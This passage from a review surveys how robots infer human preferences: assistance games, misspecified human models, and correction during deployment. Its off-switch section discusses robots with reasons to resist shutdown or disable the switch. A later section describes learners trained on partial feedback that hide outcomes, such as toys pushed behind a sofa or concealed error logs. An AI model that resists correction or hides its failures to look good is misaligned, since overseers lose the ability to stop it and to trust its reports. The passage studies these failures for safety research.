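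*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the person to be slightly wrong about the aim of the task, as long as her behaviour fits some reward function close to the true one. This would cover a teacher who gives a little too much weight to speed, but not the one who passes her laptop out of habit, because the reward function that fits her behaviour is the opposite of her own.

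Other work considers what people believe as well as what they want. A teacher may push a robot's arm too hard because she thinks it is heavier than it is, and a robot that ignores this could conclude that she likes fast movements. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is about inferring beliefs and preferences together. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the ambiguity problem from an agent's rewards to its whole picture of how the world works. It examines which actions remain possible under all the explanations that fit the agent's past behaviour, rather than trying to single out one explanation, and gives guarantees for some situations unlike those already observed.

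Bayesian learning usually assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses a learner with no hypothesis that comes arbitrarily close to the truth. The learner acts as if the hypothesis that best fits its data were correct. Its actions affect what data it gets next, so acting on a wrong hypothesis can keep producing evidence that seems to support it. A robot that avoids asking about the laptop because it is already sure of the answer is in much the same position.

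### Assistance games

In all of this work, the robot tries to work out the person's aims from what she does. An assistance game also includes what she might do to help the robot. Its two players, a person and a robot, receive the same reward. The reward depends on parameters θ that only the person knows, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions.

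*AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to two groups of researchers. Fern and colleagues studied problems in which an assistant does not know the user's goal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues then treated the person as a player who can choose to teach. They point out that a robot should not simply adopt a person's reward function as its own. If its owner likes coffee in the morning, the robot should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

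Their main example is about making office supplies. The person can make two items, and then the robot makes a larger batch of either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly more. If the robot thinks she is just making what she likes best, she has these choices:

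| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She does better to give up 0.02 points and make one of each, because the robot then learns that she values both. She needs no separate reward for teaching, since she benefits from what the robot does with the information. Making one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. So when a robot assumes that its teacher is only doing the task, she has a reason to violate that assumption by teaching.

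By the same reasoning, the robot can benefit from asking her about θ. If it knows nothing about θ, it should make 50 of each, which is worth 50. If it could first ask her for the exact value, it could choose the best batch every time, for an average of 67.8. It should therefore ask unless asking would lose more than 17.8 points. It has no reason to ask if every possible answer would lead it to make the same batch.

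Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random sets of reward parameters. The robot performed better after demonstrations chosen to inform it than after ones that only earned the most reward. The informative demonstrations worked best when the robot assumed that the person was fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing from them, and one that assumed perfection could not distinguish between the many reward functions with the same best path.

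A solution to an assistance game is a pair of policies, one for each player, and it works only if both players follow theirs. In the office example, a robot that expects to be taught will take two staples as a sign that θ is below 0.45. If θ is 0.49 and the person was just making what she liked best, the robot has ruled out the true value.

The games are also hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero*, most earlier studies used small grids and about ten or fewer possible reward parameters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for games in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step, and these can be computed fast enough for a robot to use while it is working.

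### When a robot should let itself be stopped

A robot in an assistance game can also have a reason to let the person overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that is planning an action with an uncertain value U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch it off. Its incentive to wait is

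average of [P(she allows it) × U] − max(average U, 0)

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to a person and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always makes the right decision, waiting for her to decide is worth 7 on average, because she will stop the plan whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

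If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 10 × (0.7 − e), which is more than 4 only if e is below 30%. In this example, the robot should wait as long as she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Sometimes a person is so likely to be wrong that the robot should not wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

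A false estimate of her reliability can lead the robot to the wrong decision. If the robot thinks she is wrong 40% of the time when the true figure is 5%, it will act at once and earn 4 points on average, although waiting would have earned 6.5. If it thinks she is never wrong when the true figure is 40%, it will wait and earn 3, although acting would have earned 4. The first mistake is more worrying because the robot acts before she can stop it.

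Too much confidence in the plan has the same effect. If the robot is 99% sure that its plan is good, it will wait only for someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. A robot can easily become this confident if its reward function leaves out something that matters to the person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which errors in the robot's reward function remove its reason to obey shutdown instructions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot whose model lacks relevant features obeys less than it should, while irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. The paper therefore recommends a more complex model if designers want the robot to err towards obedience.

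Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from, so designers cannot solve the problem simply by making the robot unsure of everything. Their analysis assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, use that source and then decide for itself.

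*Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the teacher never asks it to shut down needlessly and that the robot knows what she can observe. The latter condition can easily fail in a home. If a child is standing behind the robot, and the robot does not know that the teacher can see him, it may think her order to stop is a mistake.

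## Simulations and user studies in which the model of the person is wrong

A robot can be wrong about what its teacher is trying to do, which options she had, how well she reasons, what she cares about or what she can see. In theory, some of these mistakes could be disastrous and others harmless. Researchers have tested them one at a time, mostly in small simulated worlds where they know the true reward function and can measure the error in the robot's estimate.

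### Expecting a lesson when the person is just doing the task

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about how its teacher chooses her behaviour. A literal robot assumes that she is simply doing the task, while a pedagogic robot assumes that she is choosing her behaviour to inform a literal robot. The pedagogic robot can learn more from each demonstration, because it also considers why she chose that one.

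In one example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't allowed, both keep to the pavement. The robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. A robot that assumes she is literal lowers that probability to 33%, while one that assumes she is pedagogic lowers it to zero. If she is pedagogic, the first robot is only less sure than it could be. If she is literal, the second robot has permanently ruled out the grass, even though she may have picked the pavement at random.

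Milli and Dragan prove that this holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's guess. The payoffs rank as follows:

pedagogic robot with pedagogic teacher ≥ literal robot with pedagogic teacher ≥ literal robot with literal teacher ≥ pedagogic robot with literal teacher

The proof has one step for each sign:

1. The pedagogic robot makes the best possible use of a pedagogic teacher's behaviour, so a literal robot cannot do better with her.
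2. A pedagogic teacher helps a literal robot at least as much as a literal teacher does.
3. The literal robot makes the best possible use of a literal teacher's behaviour, so a pedagogic robot cannot do better with her.

The second step is an assumption about people, and it could fail if someone's attempt to be clear confuses the robot.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected on grids with coloured tiles. Each robot had to pick the most probable of the eight possible combinations of safe colours and colours that carried a penalty. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference could be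 due to chance.

Part of the reason is that people teach in different ways. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

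The obvious remedy is a more accurate model of the teacher. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's moves much better than either alone, but it did not help the robot infer the rewards. Milli and Dragan show with nine invented observations that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring its cause. In terms of the cup and the laptop, their numbers would look like this:

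| Path taken | Teachers who want distance | Teachers who want speed |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 |
| Short | 0 | 4 |

Suppose one model matches these frequencies exactly, so it expects teachers who want speed to take the middle path a third of the time. Another wrongly expects them to take it two-thirds of the time. The accurate model makes the observations four times as probable. But if the robot starts at fifty-fifty and sees the middle path, the accurate model leaves it at fifty-fifty, while the inaccurate one gives a 67% chance that the teacher wants speed. That is the right proportion, since two of the three teachers who took the middle path wanted speed. (The paper's figure for the inaccurate model's inferences includes an extra factor of two-thirds, which would reverse the result. Without it, the example works.)

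The inaccurate model does better here only because its error cancels an error in the robot's starting belief, so correcting the human model alone makes the inference worse. Two-thirds of these teachers want speed, and a robot that started from that figure would reach 67% with the accurate model.

Milli and Dragan conclude that designers may do better to keep the robot's interpretation simple and make the robot easier for people to teach. The evidence supports this for their grids, where a literal robot benefited from good teaching without expecting it. However, as in Ho and colleagues' test, both robots knew that no colour could earn points, so they could not wrongly infer from a teacher's detours that the teacher liked one colour.

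### Misjudging which options the person had

A choice is evidence of what someone wants only when compared with what else she could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye and she never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The same mistake could occur when someone teaches a robot arm. If a joint is hard to move, the teacher may never demonstrate the movement she prefers, and the robot may conclude that she dislikes that movement.

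Freedman and colleagues simulated this on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava to avoid and a goal in the far corner. A simulated person gave the best demonstration on her own list of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different list. The researchers measured regret, which here means the reward lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one. A negative value means the wrong list happened to help. There were 24 cases of each type.

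| The robot's list, compared with the person's | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she did not have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she did not have | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list often made no difference to how well the robot did. The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the two lists turns one type of error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would give the same demonstration from either list and each pair of lists is as likely in one order as in the other. The errors don't cancel out for a robot that always leaves out options, and such a robot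 also tends to be overconfident.

The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose her only two paths both cross a lot of lava and she picks the slightly better one. If all the other paths on the robot's list are shorter and cross less lava, the robot will infer that she wants long paths and lava, and it will then pursue the opposite of what she wants. Such cases are rare, but a single one with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the average in that row.

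Those lists were random, so Freedman and colleagues also tried a mistake that people might make. Most people think a task ends at its goal, so the simulated person considered only paths that finish there. The best of these was long and crossed lava. The robot's list also contained a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and the robot inferred from her demonstration that she had considered and rejected this path. The regret was 0.666, about three times the average for errors of that type.

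Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume a long list of options, since that makes the reversed inference less likely. This is reasonable, but it would not have helped with the goal or the peanuts, because the robot's list already contained everything the person had considered. The error in both cases came from an option on the list that she had not considered. They also suggest that the robot check its list with the person, which addresses this error directly. For example, a robot could show the teacher the path that avoids the lava and ask whether she had thought of it. The opposite mistake, leaving out an option she did consider, is easier to catch. If she does something that is not on the list, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

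### Treating a biased or unskilled person as competent

Even when the list of options is right, a person may choose badly because she is short-sighted, misunderstands the controls or is still learning. Hong and colleagues proved that a tiny error in the human model can in principle ruin the inferred reward, but they expected ordinary biases to do less damage. To test this, they made simulated people gradually more biased and recorded how the error in the robot's estimate of the reward grew.

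In the three grids, reaching the goal was worth 3 points and stopping at a nearer waypoint was worth 1. There was lava along the way, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The robot knew everything except the value of the goal. One simulated person underestimated the chance of slipping, so she headed for the goal when the waypoint would have been safer. A robot that assumes such a person understands the danger will tend to overestimate the goal's value. Another was short-sighted and settled for the waypoint, which makes the goal look less valuable than it is.

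Similar tests used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was from how someone flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged how far a burst of power would move the craft, and others were still learning to fly. In both the grids and the game, larger biases led to larger errors in the inferred reward, but the errors grew less than proportionally with the difference between the person's behaviour and the robot's model of it. None of these biases produced the sudden failure that the theorem allows.

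Ten people played a version of Lunar Lander with simpler controls, to provide a comparison with real behaviour. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the middle. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights of all ten and used it to stand in for the true person. They then gave the robot a series of human models, starting with a near-perfect pilot and mixing in more and more of the imitated behaviour. The robot's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as its model came closer to the imitating policy.

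This is encouraging, but the test was favourable. Each new model moved straight towards the policy the robot was trying to interpret, and the last matched it exactly. Researchers improving a human model in practice cannot count on such direct progress, and Milli and Dragan's mixture shows that a model can move closer to people's behaviour without improving the inference. Pooling ten people also hides the differences between them, and such differences caused problems for the pedagogic robot. The robot also had to infer only one unknown number in each task, whereas a household robot might have to infer dozens.

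A robot could try to learn a person's biases from data, and Hong and colleagues describe several attempts. Reddy and colleagues (2018) had the learner estimate what a person believes about the effects of her actions, which made the inferred rewards more accurate. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases of any kind from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this difficulty.

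Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a learner can sometimes infer a person's reward function better from irrational behavior than from perfect behavior, if it knows how she is irrational. In the grids, for example, a perfect planner might take the waypoint at many different values of the goal, while a person with a known bias might switch to the goal at a different value, so that her choice narrows the range the learner has to consider.

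### Correcting the robot about something it does not represent

So far, the true reward function has always been among those the robot considered. But a teacher may care about something for which the robot has no feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who turns a robot's hand to keep a cup upright. If the robot only has a feature for distance from the table, it will interpret any change in height as the purpose of the push. It then changes the weight on distance after every push, and the arm begins to swing up and down.

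Their remedy is to have the robot estimate β, the reliability of the person's choices, along with the reward function. If some reward function makes her behaviour look sensible, the estimate of β is high. If her behaviour looks careless under all of them, the estimate is low. The robot treats a low estimate as a sign that it cannot explain her behaviour, and learns little from it.

Estimating everything at once would be too slow during a physical correction, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

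β = k / [2λ × (her push² − smallest push²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and λ sets how much people are assumed to mind the effort. Suppose she pushes with a strength of 5. If she pushes almost straight down, the smallest push that lowers the arm as much might be 4.9, and the squares of the two strengths differ by about 1. If she is mostly twisting the cup, a push of 2 might have lowered the arm as much, and the squares differ by 21. The estimate of β is then about 21 times lower, which suggests she did not mean to lower the arm.

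The robot converts β into a probability that the correction concerned one of its features, and multiplies the usual change in the weights by that probability. The conversion requires earlier examples in which the researchers knew what people meant, which Bobu and colleagues obtained by asking 12 people to correct a particular feature. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had that feature than when it did not (p = 0.0017).

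Another 12 people then taught a robot arm with and without this method. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature people were trying to correct. The researchers knew what each person was trying to teach because they had first shown everyone the same desired movement.

When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β came significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the one with a fixed β (p = 0.001), and its weights fluctuated less. When the feature was present, the two did about equally well. People also noticed less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not feel that the robot understood them or completed the task any better. This makes sense because lower confidence only stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson, so the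 cup may still be at the wrong angle.

A missing feature can also go unnoticed if a known feature happens to change with it. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to move a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the person, and when its known features explained the movements badly, its confidence was low, as intended. When people started from a different position, some of their paths also stayed far from a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other paths went close to the laptop, so combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again.

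This problem gets worse as a robot's model becomes more flexible, because a robot with hundreds of features will nearly always find some combination that fits. Varied demonstrations help, but the robot has to detect that it needs them. Bobu and colleagues also point out that a low β does not show what is wrong. The robot may lack a feature, or the person may not choose the way the Boltzmann rule assumes.

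### Teaching the robot the missing feature

A robot that detects that it has failed to understand its teacher can ask for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the robot ask about the missing feature. The teacher then guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, she could start with the robot's hand over the laptop and move it steadily away. The robot could instead request more demonstrations and try to learn a new reward function directly from the positions of its joints and nearby objects, but this takes a lot of data.

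The follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), calls these movements feature traces. Each is a partial path along which the feature's value changes in only one direction. The teacher doesn't have to give the feature a numerical value, yet a single trace with 20 recorded positions gives the robot 190 ordered pairs of positions to learn from.

After learning the feature, the robot adds it to the reward function and estimates its weight. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues tested the method on a real seven-joint arm and with people in a simulated environment. The method needed less data than learning a reward function from the raw state, and the learned reward function generalized better to new situations. In the follow-up, people taught usable features and found the procedure intuitive.

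This is a more complete remedy than lowering confidence, because the robot can end up doing what the person wanted. It still depends on the robot detecting the gap, so it would not help if the robot had already interpreted a detour around the teacher as a detour around the laptop. The teacher must also be able to isolate the feature with a movement. That is easy for distance, but it is less clear how she would move an arm from "careful" to "careless" without changing several other things.

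Merker and colleagues' targeted requests (2026) address a different error, in which the robot has the right feature but is wrong about whether the teacher was paying attention to it. The requests start from features the robot already has, so they complement feature traces rather than replace them.

### Learning to look good to someone with a partial view

A teacher who knows exactly what she wants may still give misleading feedback if she cannot see everything the robot does. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand on the judgements of people who sometimes misread what the hand had achieved.

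Suppose a robot has to clear toys off the floor. To the teacher, toys in the box are worth 10 points, toys left on the floor 0, and toys pushed behind the sofa −5, because she can't find them. When the robot tries to put the toys in the box, it succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise leaves them on the floor. The teacher sees only a photograph of the floor afterwards. If the floor is empty, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the toys are in the box, so she values an empty floor at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 points.

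| What the robot does | True average value | Average value to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to put the toys in the box | 7 | 5.95 |
| Pushes the toys behind the sofa | −5 | 8.5 |

A robot trained on her ratings will push the toys behind the sofa, out of view. It can do this without intending to deceive her, and even though she has rated every photograph sensibly, because it treats her judgement of the photograph as a judgement of the room. More ratings of the same kind would only make it more confident in the wrong policy.

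Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this for learners trained on people's comparisons. They assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational but judges each attempt by what she believes happened. With unlimited data, an ordinary learner then finds the policy that looks best to her. On average, for any policy,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

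where the last two terms measure how far she rates attempts too high or too low. If the policy that looks best is not the one that is best, it must have a higher apparent value than the best policy and a lower true value. That is possible only if it raises the overestimate or reduces the underestimate. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification", in which the learner gives up real value to make its good work visible. A robot that stops to hold each toy up to the camera, and so runs out of time to finish, would be an example. The theorem requires that the same events always look the same to the person.

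Making the teacher more suspicious doesn't necessarily help. If she thought the toys were in the box less than a third of the time when the floor was empty, she would rate an empty floor below one covered in toys. The robot would then get its best ratings by leaving the toys where they were.

The learner could instead model what the person sees and believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in simulations of a software assistant that installs two programs while a simulated person reads its log. The assistant can hide error messages or produce a long log that the person would rather not read. The method that modelled the person's view learned the best policy in three of four settings, while the ordinary method learned it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback contained too little information to identify the best policy. In the setting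 where the new method failed, the assistant still hid its errors.

The same limit applies to the toys, where the teacher's ratings can show how much she values an empty floor, but not how she would rate the box and the sofa separately, because she never sees the difference. Even with a perfect model of her beliefs, the robot can't recover information that her feedback doesn't contain. When the feedback contains enough information, Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the model of her beliefs causes only a small error in what the robot learns. But they assume that the robot is given her beliefs, which would be hard to measure in a real home.

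They suggest two alternatives that give the person more information. She could inspect some attempts fully and judge the rest from a partial view, or she could ask the learner what happened. For a physical robot, inspection seems more dependable, because a second camera behind the sofa would show what happened there, while the robot's answer helps only if it is accurate.

### Training people to match the model

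All these remedies change the robot or what its teacher can see. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer, without changing what they want. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, here in the form of comparisons.)

People can compare two short clips of behaviour in more than one way. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal six moves away. In the first clip, it makes three moves towards the goal. In the second, it makes three moves away and picks up a coin. The second clip scores −2 rather than −3, so someone who adds up the points in each clip will prefer it. Someone who judges the decisions will prefer the first, because the vehicle has wasted nothing, whereas the detour loses 5 points overall. If the learner assumes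 that people add up points when they are judging decisions, it may conclude that coins matter more than the goal.

Most methods assume that people add up points. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, earlier research found that a model based on the quality of decisions fits people's answers better and leads to more accurate reward functions. They tested three ways to bring people closer to whichever model the learner uses:

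- **Showing the numbers:** people saw the quantity that the model says they should compare.
- **Training:** people learned to follow a particular model before they answered.
- **Changing the question:** people received no training, but the wording of the question pointed them towards one model.

Showing people the numbers and training them both brought their answers close to the intended model, whether that model was about points or decisions. Changing the question had a weaker effect, significant only for some models and settings. Showing the numbers is useful mainly as a proof of concept, since a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward function.

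Training has a different weakness, which is that it may not carry over to new tasks. In a follow-up, people had to apply what they had learned to a new type of task, and for one of the models, their answers no longer matched that model at all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that applying the training in this way was too tiring. This would limit the usefulness of training for household robots, which would meet new tasks all the time. Cakmak's instructed teachers show that training can also make people too confident.

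People may also have their own ideas about how to influence a learner. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues (2024 and 2025) in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they thought it should follow. Wording the question to specify whether the robot needs their honest preference or the answer they think will teach it best might reduce this. This would add almost no work for the teachers, although the evidence so far suggests that wording alone is less reliable than training them.

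## Evidence from robots trained and corrected in use

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained volunteers to behave as a learner's model of them assumed. Companies that put robots to work usually start with people who are already skilled at controlling them. Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for robots, reports in *π0.7* (2026) that the operators in one test had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots remotely.

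Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, as Karli and colleagues' robot arm did. Operators first demonstrate a task by remote control. The robot attempts it while an operator watches and takes over when necessary, and the developers retrain the model on these attempts and takeovers. In *ALOE* (2026), for example, the operator takes over when the robot is about to drop or damage a phone. If the robot fails or runs out of time, the operator resets the scene to the point of failure and shows the robot how to finish. Takeovers are frequent at first but become rarer as the robot improves.

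Some developers combine the experience of many robots. *SOP* (2026) describes an AgiBot system that continuously sends a fleet's attempts and takeovers to one central learner, which sends back updated policies. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) also trains one policy on a fleet's successes, failures and occasional takeovers. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots and no further corrections from experts. A shared policy spreads improvements quickly, but if it learns the wrong behavior from a correction, every robot could make the same mistake.

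### From demonstration to retraining

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe Physical Intelligence's method, Recap, which works as follows:

1. The company trains a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks by different robots. It then trains the model further on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
2. The robot attempts the task. Sometimes it works alone, and sometimes an expert operator takes over to prevent or repair a mistake.
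3. People judge whether each attempt succeeded.
4. The company trains a second model, called a value function, to predict how many steps remain before the robot succeeds. Situations that lead to failure get a very low value.
5. The system uses these predictions to label the robot's actions as good or bad. It always labels an operator's corrections as good.
6. The company retrains the policy on all the actions, good and bad, with the labels attached. When the robot next works, it receives the label "good" as part of its instructions and so produces the type of action that had that label.
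7. The robot tries the task again with the new policy, and the process repeats from step 2.

The labels in step 5 depend on the advantage, the quantity that MacGlashan and colleagues thought people's praise might resemble. Each step costs the robot one point, so

advantage = −(steps taken) + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value function predicts that a robot needs 400 more steps to make an espresso. If it predicts 330 more after the robot has taken 50, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, and the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20. If it instead predicts 380, the advantage is −30, perhaps because the robot fumbled the cup. The developers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as good.

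Amin and colleagues tested the robots on laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes, and human raters judged success. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry. Training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled successes per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks. On the box task, successes per hour fell after the first round of retraining but had doubled by the end of the second.

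The paper reports the number of attempts rather than the hours an operator spent. The last column of the table gives a rough upper bound on the time spent on attempts with corrections, assuming none ran past the time limit for success.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Longest possible total with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | 24 hours |
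| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | 40 hours |
| Boxes, per round | 600 | 360 | 60 hours |
| T-shirts and shorts, per round | 300 | 0 | 0 hours |

These totals leave out the time people spent judging attempts and resetting the scene. The figure for boxes could also be much too low, because the paper's main text describes the 600 attempts as the robot's own but its appendix calls them demonstrations. If the appendix is right, they could add another 100 hours of an operator's time per round.

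It is hard to tell how much the corrections contributed. The robot received no corrections on T-shirts and shorts, yet its successes per hour rose by 50% over two rounds. On the other tasks, the company added corrections and the robot's own attempts at the same time, without testing them separately. Amin and colleagues regard corrections as a way to fix large mistakes rather than to improve details such as speed. Once the robot folded T-shirts about as fast as an expert, an expert had difficulty correcting it at all.

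The company's accounts also differ on the size of the improvement. The paper says practice and corrections cut espresso failures by about half, which would mean the robot was already succeeding about 80% of the time or more. But Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the announcement of the same work, says the espresso success rate more than doubled, which means it started below 50%.

### What a takeover means to the learner

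Recap labels every correction as good. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections and that taking over disrupts the task. Assuming that every correction is good is simpler than using the Boltzmann rule, which allows for mistakes.

Another method treats a takeover as evidence that the robot's last few actions were bad. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes two more. One infers that the operator prefers her action to the robot's, and the other uses successful corrections to select which attempts to learn from. HIL-SERL, the method in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), makes fewer assumptions about what a takeover means. It adds the operator's actions to the robot's own experience and uses reinforcement learning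 to determine which actions lead to success.

Blaming the last few actions before a correction is risky because people often step in late. Suppose a robot turns a cup towards a laptop and moves straight ahead for three seconds before someone stops it. If the learner penalises only the last second, it learns that moving straight ahead was the mistake. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that many corrections come very late, and that their timing depends on what the robot did earlier as well as on its current situation.

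In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) used a simulated humanoid to test how learning is affected when an expert is slow to take over. The learner used HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the expert decides when to take over and the learner copies what the expert does. With the same amount of data, its average reward was 4,165 when the expert took over promptly and 3,343 when the expert was slow. When the expert takes over late, the learner sees how to recover from a large error but not how to avoid it.

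Zhu and colleagues also had human experts supervise simulated cars. They compared HG-DAgger with a method that penalises the moments before a takeover and their own method, which asks the expert afterwards how late each takeover was. The expert rates lateness from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash that has happened or is now unavoidable).

| Method | Average distance on the highway | Highway attempts that ended early | Roundabout attempts that ended early |
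|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the moments before a takeover | 130 | 100% | 30% |
| Copy the takeover | 510 | 85% | 36% |
| Ask how late the takeover was | 928 | 34% | 24% |

An attempt ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. Penalising the moments before a takeover worked very badly on the highway, where the learner also treated everything that happened well before a takeover as good and drove too fast. But at the roundabout, fewer attempts ended early with this method than with copying. The new method also learned from extra attempts without an expert. When those were left out, 50% of its highway attempts ended early, which was still much better than the other two methods, so asking the expert one more question seems worthwhile.

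An operator who steps in at the right time may still correct the robot badly. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, describes how skilled operators take over a humanoid robot with a headset and motion capture. They must first match their bodies to the robot's pose, and they often hesitate or pull its hand back before making progress. When the company trained the robot to copy these takeovers, the robot also learned movements that came from the operators' difficulty with the controls. It moved hesitantly and did worse at erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster than it had after training on demonstrations alone.

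XPENG's remedy is to divide each takeover into two parts at the point where the operator begins to make steady progress. The system puts a large penalty there, so everything before it, including the operator's fumbling, counts as leading to a failure. Its value function also gives extra weight to the best outcomes in the data. By the company's own measurements, the success rate rose over three rounds from 45.0% to 80.0% with the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster.

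People can also give poor corrections to robots that aren't humanoids. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people experienced in remote control as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The supervisors tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than after a single bad action. But 30.1% of their takeovers left the robot further from finishing. Finishing the task would take about 3.2 times as many steps after a typical corrective action as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for an action from a demonstration.

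These scores come from a reference policy the researchers trained, so they may undervalue sensible approaches that the policy did not use. The same comparison suggests that many corrections were unnecessary when people made them, since the human action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the person.

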